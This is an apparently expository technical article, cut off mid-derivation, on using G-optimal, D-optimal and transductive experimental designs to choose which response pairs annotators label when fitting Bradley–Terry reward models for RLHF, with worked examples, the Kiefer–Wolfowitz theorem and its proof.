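# G-optimal and transductive designs for uniform reward error over response pairs

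## Linear rewards, pairwise labels and prediction variance

G-optimal design, a method from the statistical theory of experiments, allocates a limited number of measurements to make the least certain of a set of predictions as certain as possible. Transductive design does the same when the experimenter can measure some things but has to predict others. Both apply to reward models, which turn human judgements into a training signal for language models.

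A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers use it to train a language model towards high-reward responses, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or to pick the best of several responses. To build one, they show annotators two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit the model to the answers. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that annotators are asked to compare responses because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A survey with the same title (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a typical example. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source.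 The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, which gives the reward model one bit of information.

### Why the choice of pairs matters

Human judgements cost far more than the responses they compare. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference label costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. A judgement by a strong language model costs less than a cent. A small contract with a labelling company costs about $500,000 and might deliver data weekly for six weeks. One pair may also need several labels. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset, NVIDIA required three to five annotators per sample and excluded from reward-model training any sample on which even the three closest judgements differed by more than two points. According to Lambert, preference data works best when the responses come from the current family of models, so a developer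 cannot simply reuse old labels.

The number of possible pairs grows much faster than any such budget. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe typical datasets as having between 1,000 and 100,000 prompts, with one to a few dozen responses to each. With 10,000 prompts and 20 responses to each, there are 190 pairs per prompt and 1.9 million in all. Labelling each pair once would cost about two million dollars even at the lower price. Common practice is to pick two responses per prompt at random. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, instead recommend generating many responses, which is cheap, and spending the same labelling budget on only the most informative pairs. Both groups choose the pairs before any labels arrive, which suits annotation in large batches.

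Cheap AI judges weaken the cost argument for optimal design. Lambert reports that academic work gets comparable results from AI preference labels, although the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Optimal design reduces the effect of noise but not of a bias that all the labels share, so it is more useful for human labels.

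### Linear rewards and the Bradley–Terry model

To work out which pairs are informative, the theory needs a reward of simple form. It assumes

r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y),

where x is the prompt, y the response, φ(x,y) a vector of d numbers that describe the response (its features), and θ an unknown vector of d weights. This is fairly close to practice. Lambert describes the standard reward model as a language model with a small linear layer on top of its final hidden state, the vector that the network has computed by the end of the text. According to Liu and colleagues, this vector has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. The theory departs from practice in holding φ fixed. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that reward learning for OpenAI's InstructGPT could change the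 features as well, and that they freeze them to keep the analysis simple.

A comparison of two responses y and y′ to the same prompt involves the features only through the feature difference

b = φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′).

The true reward difference between the two responses, or gap, is θ·b. Under the Bradley–Terry model (1952), the annotator prefers y to y′ with probability σ(θ·b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This probability is 50 per cent for a gap of 0, 88 per cent for a gap of 2 and 98 per cent for a gap of 4. Adding the same constant to all rewards does not change these probabilities. Any feature with the same value for both responses, such as one that records only the topic of the prompt, cancels in b, so no number of labels can reveal its weight. This does not matter if the reward model only has to compare responses to the same prompt.

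Fitting the model means choosing the θ under which the observed choices are most probable, which is maximum-likelihood estimation. Write aᵢ = 1 if the annotator preferred the first response of pair i, and aᵢ = 0 otherwise. The estimate θ̂ maximises

Σ [aᵢ log σ(θ·bᵢ) + (1 − aᵢ) log σ(−θ·bᵢ)].

This is ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as inputs. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ (aᵢ − σ(θ̂·bᵢ)) bᵢ = 0, so for every feature, the sum of the differences weighted by the annotators' choices aᵢ equals the sum weighted by the fitted probabilities σ(θ̂·bᵢ). For a new pair with feature difference b, the predicted reward difference is θ̂·b.

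### How uncertain a prediction is

The size of the error in θ̂·b is easiest to derive for a simpler kind of label. Suppose annotators could report the reward difference itself, with some noise, so that the label for pair i is zᵢ = θ·bᵢ + εᵢ. The errors εᵢ are independent, with mean zero and variance s². The least-squares estimate is

θ̂ = (Σ bᵢbᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ bᵢzᵢ,

where bᵢbᵢᵀ is the d × d matrix of products of the entries of bᵢ. Putting in the expression for zᵢ gives θ̂ − θ = (Σ bᵢbᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ bᵢεᵢ. Because the errors are independent, the covariance matrix of θ̂ is s²(Σ bᵢbᵢᵀ)⁻¹. The predicted reward difference for any pair b, whether or not anybody labelled it, then has variance

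s² bᵀ(Σ bᵢbᵢᵀ)⁻¹b.

Now let a design λ say what share of the n labels each pair receives, so that pair j gets nλⱼ of them. The sum Σ bᵢbᵢᵀ becomes n times the design matrix

M(λ) = Σⱼ λⱼ bⱼbⱼᵀ,

and the variance becomes (s²/n) · bᵀM(λ)⁻¹b. The annotators determine s² and the budget determines n. Only the last factor, bᵀM(λ)⁻¹b, depends on which pairs the developer sends out, and it is the prediction variance of b under the design. A pair with prediction variance 4 needs twice as many labels as a pair with prediction variance 2 to reach the same precision. The features alone determine the prediction variance, so a developer can compute it for every pair before paying for a single label.

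Real annotators choose between two responses instead of giving a number, and the information in their choice depends on the reward gap θ·b. A Bradley–Terry label on pair b adds σ′(θ·b) bbᵀ to the information about θ, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function σ and equals p(1 − p) for a preference probability p. The information in a label is the squared slope of the probability divided by the variance of the label. Since that variance is also p(1 − p), the ratio reduces to p(1 − p). This factor is largest, at 1/4, when the two responses are equally good. It falls to 0.105 at a gap of 2 and to 0.018, about a fourteenth of the maximum, at a gap of 4. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* has the same formula for examinations, where a question far too easy or far too hard for a pupil gives little information about the pupil's ability.

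When all the gaps are close to zero, each label carries information of about 1/4, and for large n the variance of a predicted reward difference is about (4/n) · bᵀM(λ)⁻¹b, which is the least-squares formula with s² = 4. This is the best case, because no label can carry more than 1/4. Large gaps raise the variance and make some pairs more informative than others. A developer who knew the gaps could weight the pairs by how informative they are, but the labels are collected to estimate the gaps, which is the practical reason for using the unweighted matrix M(λ).

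### Designs, query sets and target sets

A design is thus a probability distribution over pairs. With 1,000 labels, a pair with λⱼ = 0.02 gets 20 of them, from 20 annotators or from repeated judgements. Treating the shares as continuous numbers turns a hard selection problem into a smooth optimisation, but the shares must then be converted into whole numbers of labels. Han and colleagues draw the pairs at random from the design. Fiez, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits*, warn that random draws can leave the worst prediction variance well above its planned value, and use rounding rules with a guarantee. The rule in their experiments keeps this variance within a factor 1 + ε of the planned value once the number of samples reaches (d(d+1)/2 + 1)/ε. That number is manageable for small d, but with 4,096 features and ε = 1/5 it is about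 42 million, so the guarantee is of no practical use for a reward model that uses a full hidden state. They also describe a rule that needs far fewer samples, a number proportional to d/ε².

The query set Q contains the feature differences of the pairs that annotators can label, and the design distributes labels over it. The target set T contains the feature differences of the pairs whose reward difference the model must predict well. The two sets may coincide, but they don't have to, because the labelled pairs enter the formula for prediction variance through M(λ) and the predicted pair enters through b. Fiez and colleagues give the example of a bartender who pours affordable whiskies in a tasting to learn what a customer likes, and then has to recommend an expensive bottle. For a reward model, Q might come from pairs of responses from today's language model, and T from pairs that the reward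 model will have to compare later.

The feature difference of every target pair must be a linear combination of the feature differences of labelled pairs. Otherwise, the labels give no information about part of the target pair's reward difference, and its prediction variance is infinite.

### A small error on every target pair

The aim is a small prediction error on all pairs in the target set at once. A small average error is a weaker condition, because a few pairs can still have large errors if the others are accurate. Minimizing the error in θ is a different goal, because that error weights all directions in feature space equally, including those that no target pair uses.

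The choice between average and worst-case error changes which designs look good. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) minimises the largest error and leaves the average to future work. It describes a case in which labelling everything equally goes wrong. In a simplified version, 999 of 1,000 pairs share the feature difference (1,0) and the last has (0,1). Equal labelling gives the last pair a thousandth of the labels, so its prediction variance is 1,000, while each of the others has a variance of about 1. If half the labels go to the last pair and half to the other 999 together, every pair has variance 2. The average variance over the 1,000 pairs is 2 under both designs, but the worst is 500 times as large under equal labelling.

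### A running example

An even smaller example shows how a pair can have high prediction variance without being rare. One prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with features (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). The three comparisons have feature differences b₁ = (1,0) for B against A, b₂ = (0,1) for C against A, and b₃ = (1,−1) for B against C. All three are in both the query set and the target set.

Suppose a developer treats A as the baseline and has annotators compare only B with A and C with A, with half the labels on each. The design matrix is then

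M(λ) = ½ b₁b₁ᵀ + ½ b₂b₂ᵀ,

which is half the identity matrix. Its inverse is twice the identity, so the prediction variance of any pair is twice the squared length of its feature difference.

| Pair | Feature difference | Share of labels | Prediction variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | b₁ = (1,0) | ½ | 2 |
| C against A | b₂ = (0,1) | ½ | 2 |
| B against C | b₃ = (1,−1) | 0 | 4 |

The prediction is worst for B against C, the pair that nobody labelled. Since b₃ = b₁ − b₂, the model predicts this difference by subtracting one estimate from the other, and the variances of the two independent estimates add. With 100 least-squares labels and s² = 1, the standard error is 0.14 for each labelled pair and 0.20 for B against C. If B and C are both clearly better than A, choosing the best response depends on the comparison between them. Labelling all three pairs equally makes every prediction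 variance 2, and no other allocation gives a smaller maximum variance.

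## The G-optimal criterion and the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

With three pairs, a few trials are enough to find the best allocation of labels, but a developer with 1.9 million pairs cannot try allocations one by one. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem (1960) gives the smallest possible maximum prediction variance for any set of pairs, which makes it quick to check whether a given design reaches that minimum.

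### The criterion

Write v(b) = bᵀM(λ)⁻¹b for the prediction variance of pair b under the design λ. A G-optimal design minimises

g(λ) = max v(b) over all b in the query set Q.

Under the G-optimal criterion, the target set is the query set, so the model has to predict well on every pair that annotators could label, including the many they never see. A D-optimal design instead maximises det M(λ). This minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid, the region of plausible values for θ around the estimate, because that volume is proportional to 1/√det M(λ).

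Lecture notes from the University of Washington also list A-optimal design, which minimises the trace of M(λ)⁻¹ and so the expected squared error of the estimate of θ, and E-optimal design, which minimises the largest variance of that estimate along any unit direction. Both depend on the units of the features. If a developer doubles one feature and halves its weight, every reward stays the same, but the A-optimal and E-optimal designs generally change. The G-optimal and D-optimal designs are unaffected by any invertible linear change of features. Replacing every b by Lb, for an invertible matrix L, turns M into LMLᵀ, so bᵀM⁻¹b is unchanged. The determinant is multiplied by the same factor for every design, so the ranking of designs is also unchanged. This is useful for reward models because the scale of an entry in a hidden state is arbitrary.

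The choice of criterion matters even in the small example. The A-optimal design gives only about 15 per cent of the labels to the comparison of B with C, and the prediction variance for that pair is 2.73.

### The theorem

The G-criterion concerns the worst prediction, and the D-criterion concerns the volume of a region in parameter space. *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems* (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1960) proves that they have the same solutions. The proof is for regression with numerical observations whose mean is a linear combination of d known functions and whose errors are uncorrelated and have the same variance. For pairs of responses, these functions are the d entries of the feature difference b.

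The theorem has two conditions. Q must be compact, which every finite set is, and it must span all d dimensions. For any design λ with an invertible matrix M(λ), the following are then equivalent:

- λ is D-optimal.
- λ is G-optimal.
- The largest prediction variance over Q is exactly d.

Raw features often fail the spanning condition because a feature that depends only on the prompt cancels in b. In that case, we work in the subspace that Q spans and let d be its dimension.

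The equivalence also assumes that every label is equally informative and that Q and the target set T are the same. *An Experimental Design Approach for Regret Minimization in Logistic Bandits* (2022) points out that with logistic labels the G-optimal value may be far above d. If T differs from Q, the link with the determinant no longer holds. Mukherjee and colleagues give a version of the theorem for lists of responses, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives one for responses sampled from a language model.

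The theorem holds for shares that can take any value between 0 and 1. Kiefer and Wolfowitz remark that, for a fixed number of labels, the best whole-number allocations depend on that number and differ between the two criteria. Rounding an optimal design makes it only slightly worse when there are many labels. In the example, four labels split 2, 1 and 1 give a largest prediction variance of 2.4, while a hundred labels split 34, 33 and 33 give 2.01.

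### The proof

The proof begins with the average prediction variance of the labelled pairs, each weighted by its share of the labels. A number equals its own trace, and the trace of a product stays the same when the last factor moves to the front, so

Σⱼ λⱼ bⱼᵀM⁻¹bⱼ = Σⱼ λⱼ trace(M⁻¹bⱼbⱼᵀ) = trace(M⁻¹M) = d.

The largest prediction variance is at least the average, so g(λ) ≥ d for every design, and any design whose largest prediction variance equals d is G-optimal. The identity also explains why the average variance was 2 in the earlier example with 1,000 pairs and two features, even though equal labelling gave the last pair a high variance.

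The next step connects the prediction variance to the determinant. Suppose a developer takes a small share α of the labels away from the current design, in proportion, and gives it to one pair b. The design matrix becomes (1 − α)M + αbbᵀ, and its log-determinant is

log det M + d log(1 − α) + log(1 + (α/(1 − α)) v(b)).

The term d log(1 − α) is the loss from giving the old labels less weight, and the last term is the gain from the new ones. At α = 0 the slope of the whole expression is v(b) − d, so moving labels to a pair raises the determinant if the pair's prediction variance is above d and lowers it if the variance is below d. The gradient of log det M in the direction of b is the prediction variance of b.

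If λ is D-optimal, no move can raise the determinant, so v(b) − d ≤ 0 for every b in Q. The largest prediction variance is therefore at most d. Since it is never below d, it equals d.

For the converse, let λ be a design whose largest prediction variance is d, and let η be any other design. As labels move from λ towards η, the log-determinant starts with slope Σⱼ ηⱼ v(bⱼ) − d. This is an average of prediction variances, none above d, minus d, so it is zero or negative. The determinant could still rise further along the path, and concavity is needed to exclude that. One can choose a matrix L for which LM(λ)Lᵀ is the identity and LM(η)Lᵀ is diagonal, with entries δ₁, …, δ_d. Along the path, the log-determinant is a constant plus

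Σᵢ log(1 − α + αδᵢ),

a sum of concave functions of α. A concave function that does not rise at the start never rises, so det M(η) ≤ det M(λ), and λ is D-optimal.

It remains to show that every G-optimal design has a largest prediction variance of d. Q is compact, so the determinant attains its maximum and a D-optimal design exists. The largest prediction variance of that design is d, so the minimum of g is d, and every G-optimal design attains it.

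The sum of logarithms is strictly concave unless every δᵢ is 1, that is, unless M(η) = M(λ). If two D-optimal designs had different matrices, a half-and-half mixture of them would therefore have a larger determinant than either. So all D-optimal designs share one matrix M, and a given pair has the same prediction variance under each of them, although the designs may label different pairs. For the four feature differences (1,0), (0,1), (1,1)/√2 and (1,−1)/√2, it is optimal to split the labels evenly between the first two, evenly between the last two, or according to any mixture of these two designs. When several designs are optimal, a developer can choose the one whose pairs are cheapest to label.

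### What an optimal design looks like

The smallest worst-case variance is d for any number of pairs that span d dimensions, so with the same features it is the same for 1.9 million pairs as for 1,000. Under equal labelling, however, the worst variance can be as large as the number of pairs, as it was for the last of the 1,000. Adding pairs to Q can still make some predictions worse, because the design must also cover the new pairs, but the optimal maximum never exceeds d.

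The number of features d, however, strongly affects the error. In the best case for Bradley–Terry labels, with all reward gaps close to zero, the variance of the least certain predicted reward difference is about 4d/n for n labels. With 100,000 labels, the standard error is 0.06 for 100 features and 0.40 for the 4,096 features of a full LLaMA 7B hidden state. A reward gap of 0.40 corresponds to a 60 per cent preference, so with 4,096 features even an optimal dataset of 100,000 labels would leave many close comparisons uncertain, unless the developer reduces the number of features or adds assumptions about θ.

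Every pair that receives labels has a prediction variance of exactly d, because the weighted average over these pairs is d and none of them exceeds d. Pairs without labels have a variance of at most d. No pair gets more than a share 1/d of the labels, because a pair with share λⱼ has a variance of at most 1/λⱼ from its own labels alone, and every labelled pair has variance d. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the last pair reaches this limit with half of the labels.

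An optimal design must label at least d different pairs, or the labels would leave some direction unmeasured. If it labels exactly d, each gets the same share, 1/d. At the other end, some optimal design labels no more than d(d+1)/2 pairs. The reason is that a symmetric d × d matrix has only d(d+1)/2 free entries. If a design labels more pairs than that, their matrices bⱼbⱼᵀ are linearly dependent, so there are numbers cⱼ, not all zero, with

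Σⱼ cⱼbⱼbⱼᵀ = 0.

Multiplying by M⁻¹ and taking the trace gives d Σⱼ cⱼ = 0, because every labelled pair has variance d, so the cⱼ sum to zero. Changing the shares in proportion to the cⱼ changes neither their total nor the matrix M, and the developer can continue until one pair's share reaches zero. Repeating this removes pairs until at most d(d+1)/2 remain.

For 20 features, the bound is 210 pairs, regardless of how many candidates there are. For 4,096 features, it is about 8.4 million, which exceeds the total number of pairs in the 10,000-prompt example, so it imposes no limit there. According to the University of Washington notes, a design that is optimal up to a constant factor can use far fewer pairs, a number proportional to d.

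A short list of pairs also makes rounding easier to control. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, study a planner who asks people to compare possible allocations of a resource, for instance households that shift their electricity use to help the grid. Out of n questions, the planner holds back d(d+1)/2, distributes the rest according to the D-optimal shares, and rounds each number up. The reserve covers the rounding. The largest value of bᵀ(Σ bᵢbᵢᵀ)⁻¹b, the prediction variance divided by the number of labels, is then at most

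d / (n − d(d+1)/2).

With 20 features and 2,000 labels, this is 0.0112, compared with 0.0100 for an ideal design that allows fractional labels. When the features are a full hidden state, this guarantee also holds only with millions of labels.

### The smallest ellipsoid around the pairs

The theorem also has a geometric form. For an optimal design, consider the ellipsoid

E = {x : xᵀM⁻¹x ≤ d}.

The ellipsoid E contains every feature difference in Q, because no prediction variance exceeds d, and the labelled pairs lie on its surface. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) note in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that E is the minimum-volume ellipsoid containing Q. Strictly, it is the smallest such ellipsoid centred at the origin. This restriction makes no difference for pairs, because swapping the two responses turns b into −b without changing the information in the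 label, so we can assume Q contains both.

To prove the minimum property, let N be the matrix of any other centred ellipsoid {x : xᵀN⁻¹x ≤ d} that contains Q. Averaging bᵀN⁻¹b over the optimal design gives trace(N⁻¹M) ≤ d. The trace is the sum of the d eigenvalues of N⁻¹M and the determinant is their product, so the AM–GM inequality gives det(N⁻¹M) ≤ 1, and hence det M ≤ det N. The volume of each ellipsoid is proportional to the square root of the determinant of its matrix, so E is the smaller one.

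The design with the largest determinant yields the smallest ellipsoid containing Q, even though the volume of {x : xᵀM⁻¹x ≤ d} increases with det M. Every other design matrix M gives an ellipsoid too small to contain all of Q. In the example, the design that compares B and C only with A gives the unit circle. The feature differences (1,0) and (0,1) lie on it, but (1,−1), for B against C, lies outside. The smallest circle centered at the origin that contains all three points has radius √2 and area 6.28. The optimal design gives the ellipse x² + xy + y² ≤ 1, which passes through all three points and has area 3.63.

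The picture also shows that pairs strictly inside E get no labels. Annotators see the pairs at the edge of the cloud, whose responses differ strongly in some combination of features. This is sensible for numerical labels with constant noise, since a longer feature difference produces a larger signal, but it is more doubtful when annotators choose between two responses, because a long feature difference may come with a large reward gap that makes the answer almost certain.

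### From three responses to K

In the example with A, B and C, equal labelling gives

M = ⅓(b₁b₁ᵀ + b₂b₂ᵀ + b₃b₃ᵀ) = ⅓ [[2,−1],[−1,2]] and M⁻¹ = [[2,1],[1,2]].

The prediction variance of b₁ = (1,0) is the upper left entry of M⁻¹, which is 2, and that of b₂ = (0,1) is the lower right entry, also 2. For b₃ = (1,−1) it is 2 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 2. The maximum equals d = 2, so by the theorem no allocation can make it smaller.

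The same holds for K responses to one prompt whose features are independent, in the sense that the feature differences span K − 1 dimensions, the most that K responses allow. Since prediction variances do not depend on the units of the features, one may give response i the feature vector eᵢ, with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. There are K(K−1)/2 pairs, with feature differences eᵢ − eⱼ, and

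Σ (eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ = K·I − 11ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all pairs and 11ᵀ is the matrix of ones. The entries of a feature difference sum to zero, so the matrix of ones has no effect on it, and the sum acts as multiplication by K. Dividing by the number of pairs gives a design matrix that acts as multiplication by 2/(K − 1). Each feature difference has squared length 2, so its prediction variance is 2 · (K − 1)/2 = K − 1. This equals d, and equal labelling of all pairs is therefore optimal.

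Labelling every pair of the K responses equally often is the only optimal design. All optimal designs have the same design matrix, and only pair (i, j) contributes to entry (i, j), so changing the shares would change the matrix. The design labels K(K−1)/2 pairs, which equals the general bound d(d+1)/2 for d = K − 1, so that bound cannot be lowered. With 20 responses, the optimal design labels all 190 pairs and gives each a variance of 19. Comparing 19 responses with a common baseline also gives those 19 pairs a variance of 19, but gives the other 171 a variance of 38.

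Independent features are an extreme case, because using them amounts to estimating a separate reward for every response. If five features can describe the differences among the 20 responses, the largest variance falls from 19 to 5, and 15 pairs are enough.

### Checking a design and computing one

Since the optimal value is known in advance, a developer can judge a design without knowing the best one. The developer computes M(λ)⁻¹, finds the largest prediction variance over Q, and divides it by d. A ratio of 1 proves that the design is optimal. A ratio of 1.1 means the design needs 10 per cent more labels than an optimal one to reach the same worst-case precision. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) stresses that this replaces a comparison with every possible design. The search for the maximum must cover all of Q, because a random sample of pairs might miss the worst one. For 1.9 million pairs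 and 4,096 features, that takes about 32 trillion multiplications, which one modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

Kiefer and Wolfowitz recommend guessing the general form of a good design, maximising the determinant within that form, and then checking whether the largest variance is d. In the example, B and C play symmetrical roles, so a natural guess gives a share w to B against C and (1 − w)/2 to each comparison with A. The determinant is then (1 − w)(1 + 3w)/4.

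| Share of B against C | Determinant of M | Variance, B or C against A | Variance, B against C | Largest variance ÷ d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 1/6 | 0.313 | 1.87 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 0.313 | 2.40 | 1.60 | 1.20 |

The determinant peaks at w = 1/3, where the largest variance is 2. This value proves that the design is the best of all designs, not only of the symmetrical ones. The two criteria have the same optimum but can rank other designs differently. In the table, the designs with w = 1/6 and w = 1/2 have the same determinant, but their largest variances are 2.67 and 2.40. A developer who stops short of the optimum should therefore look at the largest variance, not the determinant.

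The determinant is easier to optimize than the largest variance. Around w = 1/3 it is a smooth curve with a flat top. The largest variance has a corner there, where its slope jumps from −3 to 1.5 because the worst pair changes from B against C to the comparisons with A. With many pairs, the largest variance has many such corners, and its slope at any point depends only on the pairs that are worst there. The log-determinant is smooth and concave, and its gradient contains the prediction variances of all pairs. Landolt and colleagues therefore compute a D-optimal design, although they want to control the worst-case variance. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) does the same for human rankings of several items at a time.

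The usual way to compute a G-optimal design is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which Scheid and colleagues use to select pairs for reward modelling. It repeatedly finds the pair with the largest prediction variance and moves some of the labels to it, until the largest variance is close enough to d. For infinite query sets, Landolt and colleagues cite a procedure by Hazan and Karnin that labels only d pairs and comes within a factor of order √d of the G-optimal value, if the developer has a routine that finds the best option under any given weights.

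## Uniform reward error bounds under Bradley–Terry labels

The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem assumes equally informative labels, but a Bradley–Terry label is less informative when the reward gap is larger. Also, a small variance for each pair does not make all predictions accurate at once, because among 1.9 million predictions, a few will be off by several standard errors.

### What the logistic weights change

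Write w(b) = σ′(θ·b) for the weight of a label on pair b, which is at most 1/4. A label allocated by the design λ carries, on average, the information

H(λ) = Σⱼ λⱼ w(bⱼ) bⱼbⱼᵀ,

and for large n the predicted reward difference for pair b has variance bᵀH(λ)⁻¹b / n. Call bᵀH(λ)⁻¹b the reward variance of b. It takes the place of the prediction variance bᵀM(λ)⁻¹b, which ignores the weights.

The theorem survives in a changed form. Multiply each feature difference by the square root of its weight, giving c = √w(b) · b. Then H(λ) is the ordinary design matrix of the rescaled vectors c, and the earlier proof applies to them without change. For a given θ, the following are therefore equivalent:

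- λ maximises det H(λ).
- λ minimises the largest weighted variance w(b) · bᵀH(λ)⁻¹b over Q.
- The largest weighted variance over Q is exactly d.

The review *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* credits White (1973) and several later authors with extending the equivalence to nonlinear models. Statisticians call the resulting design locally D-optimal because it is optimal only for the θ used to compute the weights.

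The weighted variance measures how well the model predicts annotators' choices. A small error in the reward difference changes the predicted preference probability by w(b) times that error, so the variance of the probability is w(b)² · bᵀH⁻¹b / n. Dividing this by w(b), the variance of a single label, gives the weighted variance divided by n. A locally D-optimal design therefore makes the predicted probabilities uniformly accurate relative to the noise in one label. A developer who wants accurate rewards has a different goal, because this design allows a large error in the reward difference wherever annotators nearly always agree and the probability hardly changes.

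Maximizing the determinant of H and minimizing the largest reward variance can require different designs, even with only two orthogonal pairs. Let b₁ = (1,0) have a reward gap of 0 and b₂ = (0,1) a gap of 2.89, which means 95 per cent of annotators prefer the same response in the second pair. Their weights are 0.25 and 0.05. If b₁ gets a share p of the labels, the determinant of H is 0.0125 · p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. The reward variances are 4/p and 20/(1 − p), and the larger one is minimized when they are equal, at p = 1/6.

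| Design | Share of b₁ | Share of b₂ | Reward variance of b₁ | Reward variance of b₂ | Largest weighted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locally D-optimal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 8 | 40 | 2 |
| Minimax | 1/6 | 5/6 | 24 | 24 | 6 |

The locally D-optimal design reaches a weighted variance of d = 2, as the theorem requires, but it needs 1.67 times as many labels as the minimax design to achieve the same worst-case reward error. The difference can be larger with more features. With 100 orthogonal pairs, 99 with weight 0.25 and one with weight 0.05, the largest reward variance is 2,000 under the locally D-optimal design and 416 under the minimax design.

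The equivalence fails for reward variances because the labels measure the rescaled vectors √w(b) · b, while the predictions concern the original vectors b. The minimax problem is still convex in the shares, so a computer can solve it. But maximizing the determinant is no longer guaranteed to solve it, and the developer does not know the optimal value in advance.

The labels in the example split evenly, as they do in any locally D-optimal design that labels exactly d pairs. For such a design, det H is the product of the d shares times a constant, and the weights affect only the constant, so the optimal shares are all 1/d. *Locally optimal designs for generalized linear models* (2019) gives the exact condition under which equal shares on ν + 1 points are optimal for a model with ν two-level factors. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) restates a theorem by Yang and colleagues in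 which a logistic model has an optimal design with equal shares on 2ᵏ points. In such cases the weights help determine which pairs get labels, but not how many each pair gets.

The weights also reduce the influence of very long feature differences, which an unweighted design favours. Among pairs whose feature differences point in the same direction, doubling b doubles the gap z, and the information about that direction is proportional to z²σ′(z). This peaks at a gap of 2.4, where 92 per cent of annotators prefer the better response. At larger gaps, the answers are so predictable that σ′(z) shrinks faster than z² grows.

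The same curve applies to the choice of annotators. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each annotator a rationality β that multiplies the reward gap, so a label's information is β²σ′(βθ·b) bbᵀ. They prove that the most rational annotator is not always the most informative. At a gap of 1, the factor β²σ′(β) is 0.20 for an annotator with β = 1, rises to 0.44 at β = 2.4, and falls to 0.17 at β = 5.

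### Choosing a design without knowing θ

The weights depend on θ, which the labels are supposed to reveal. One remedy is to ignore the weights, compute the D-optimal design for M(λ), and bound the damage. Let κ be the smallest weight in the query set. Then H(λ) is at least κM(λ), in the sense that the difference has no negative eigenvalues, so

bᵀH(λ)⁻¹b ≤ bᵀM(λ)⁻¹b / κ ≤ d/κ

for every pair in Q. In the example the unweighted design also splits the labels half and half, and its worst reward variance is 40 = 2/0.05, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

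No weight exceeds 1/4, so the largest reward variance is at least 4d under any design, even one computed with knowledge of θ. The unweighted design therefore needs at most 1/(4κ) times as many labels as the best possible design.

| Largest gap in Q | Smallest weight κ | Bound d/κ | Most labels needed, relative to the best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 4d | 1 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 9.5d | 2.4 |
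| 4 | 0.018 | 57d | 14 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 2,983d | 746 |

This is tolerable when the gaps are moderate. In *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020) fitted logistic models to human comparisons of shoes, such as which of two looked sportier, and found smallest weights on the order of 0.1. However, one lopsided pair in a large query set is enough to make κ tiny. The bound is then very loose, although the design may still be good.

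Liu and colleagues object that Scheid and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues leave out the weights, so their designs may not be optimal. The objection is correct if the aim is the smallest confidence ellipsoid. It matters less for the worst reward error, because the locally D-optimal design has the same guarantee. Its weighted variance is at most d, which also implies only that the reward variance is at most d/κ. A developer who estimates the weights should therefore put them into the minimax criterion rather than the determinant.

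The other remedy is to estimate the weights. Jun and colleagues allocate a warm-up batch by the unweighted G-optimal design and fit a first estimate θ̂₀. They then replace w(b) with σ′(θ̂₀·b) and choose the next design to minimize the largest estimated variance. The estimate can be rough because the logarithm of σ′ has a slope between −1 and 1, so if every estimated gap is within 1 of the truth, every weight is correct up to a factor of e, about 2.7. In the example, suppose the warm-up estimates the gap of b₂ as 2 when it is actually 2.89. The estimated minimax design then gives b₂ 70 per cent of the labels, and its true reward variance is 28, compared with 24 for the ideal design and 40 for the even split.

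Liu and colleagues update the weights after each label or batch, refitting θ̂ and selecting the pair and annotator that most increase the determinant of the estimated information. They prove that the covariance of their estimate approaches that of the locally D-optimal design as the number of labels goes to infinity. They don't establish how many labels this takes, and the limiting design still optimizes the determinant, so it shares that criterion's weakness on lopsided pairs.

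### From one pair to all pairs

The best-case variance of 4d/n, which applies when reward gaps are near zero, gives a first estimate of the budget. With d = 1,000 features, a standard error of 0.1 on every pair requires 4,000/n = 0.01, or n = 400,000 labels. At a dollar a label, that costs $400,000, less than the $500,000 labelling contract mentioned earlier. A reward error of 0.1 would turn an even preference into one of 52.5 per cent.

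A standard error of 0.1 still leaves many errors well above 0.1. To bound the error on all pairs at once, one can start from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

|b·(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ √(bᵀH⁻¹b / n) · √(n(θ̂ − θ)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ)).

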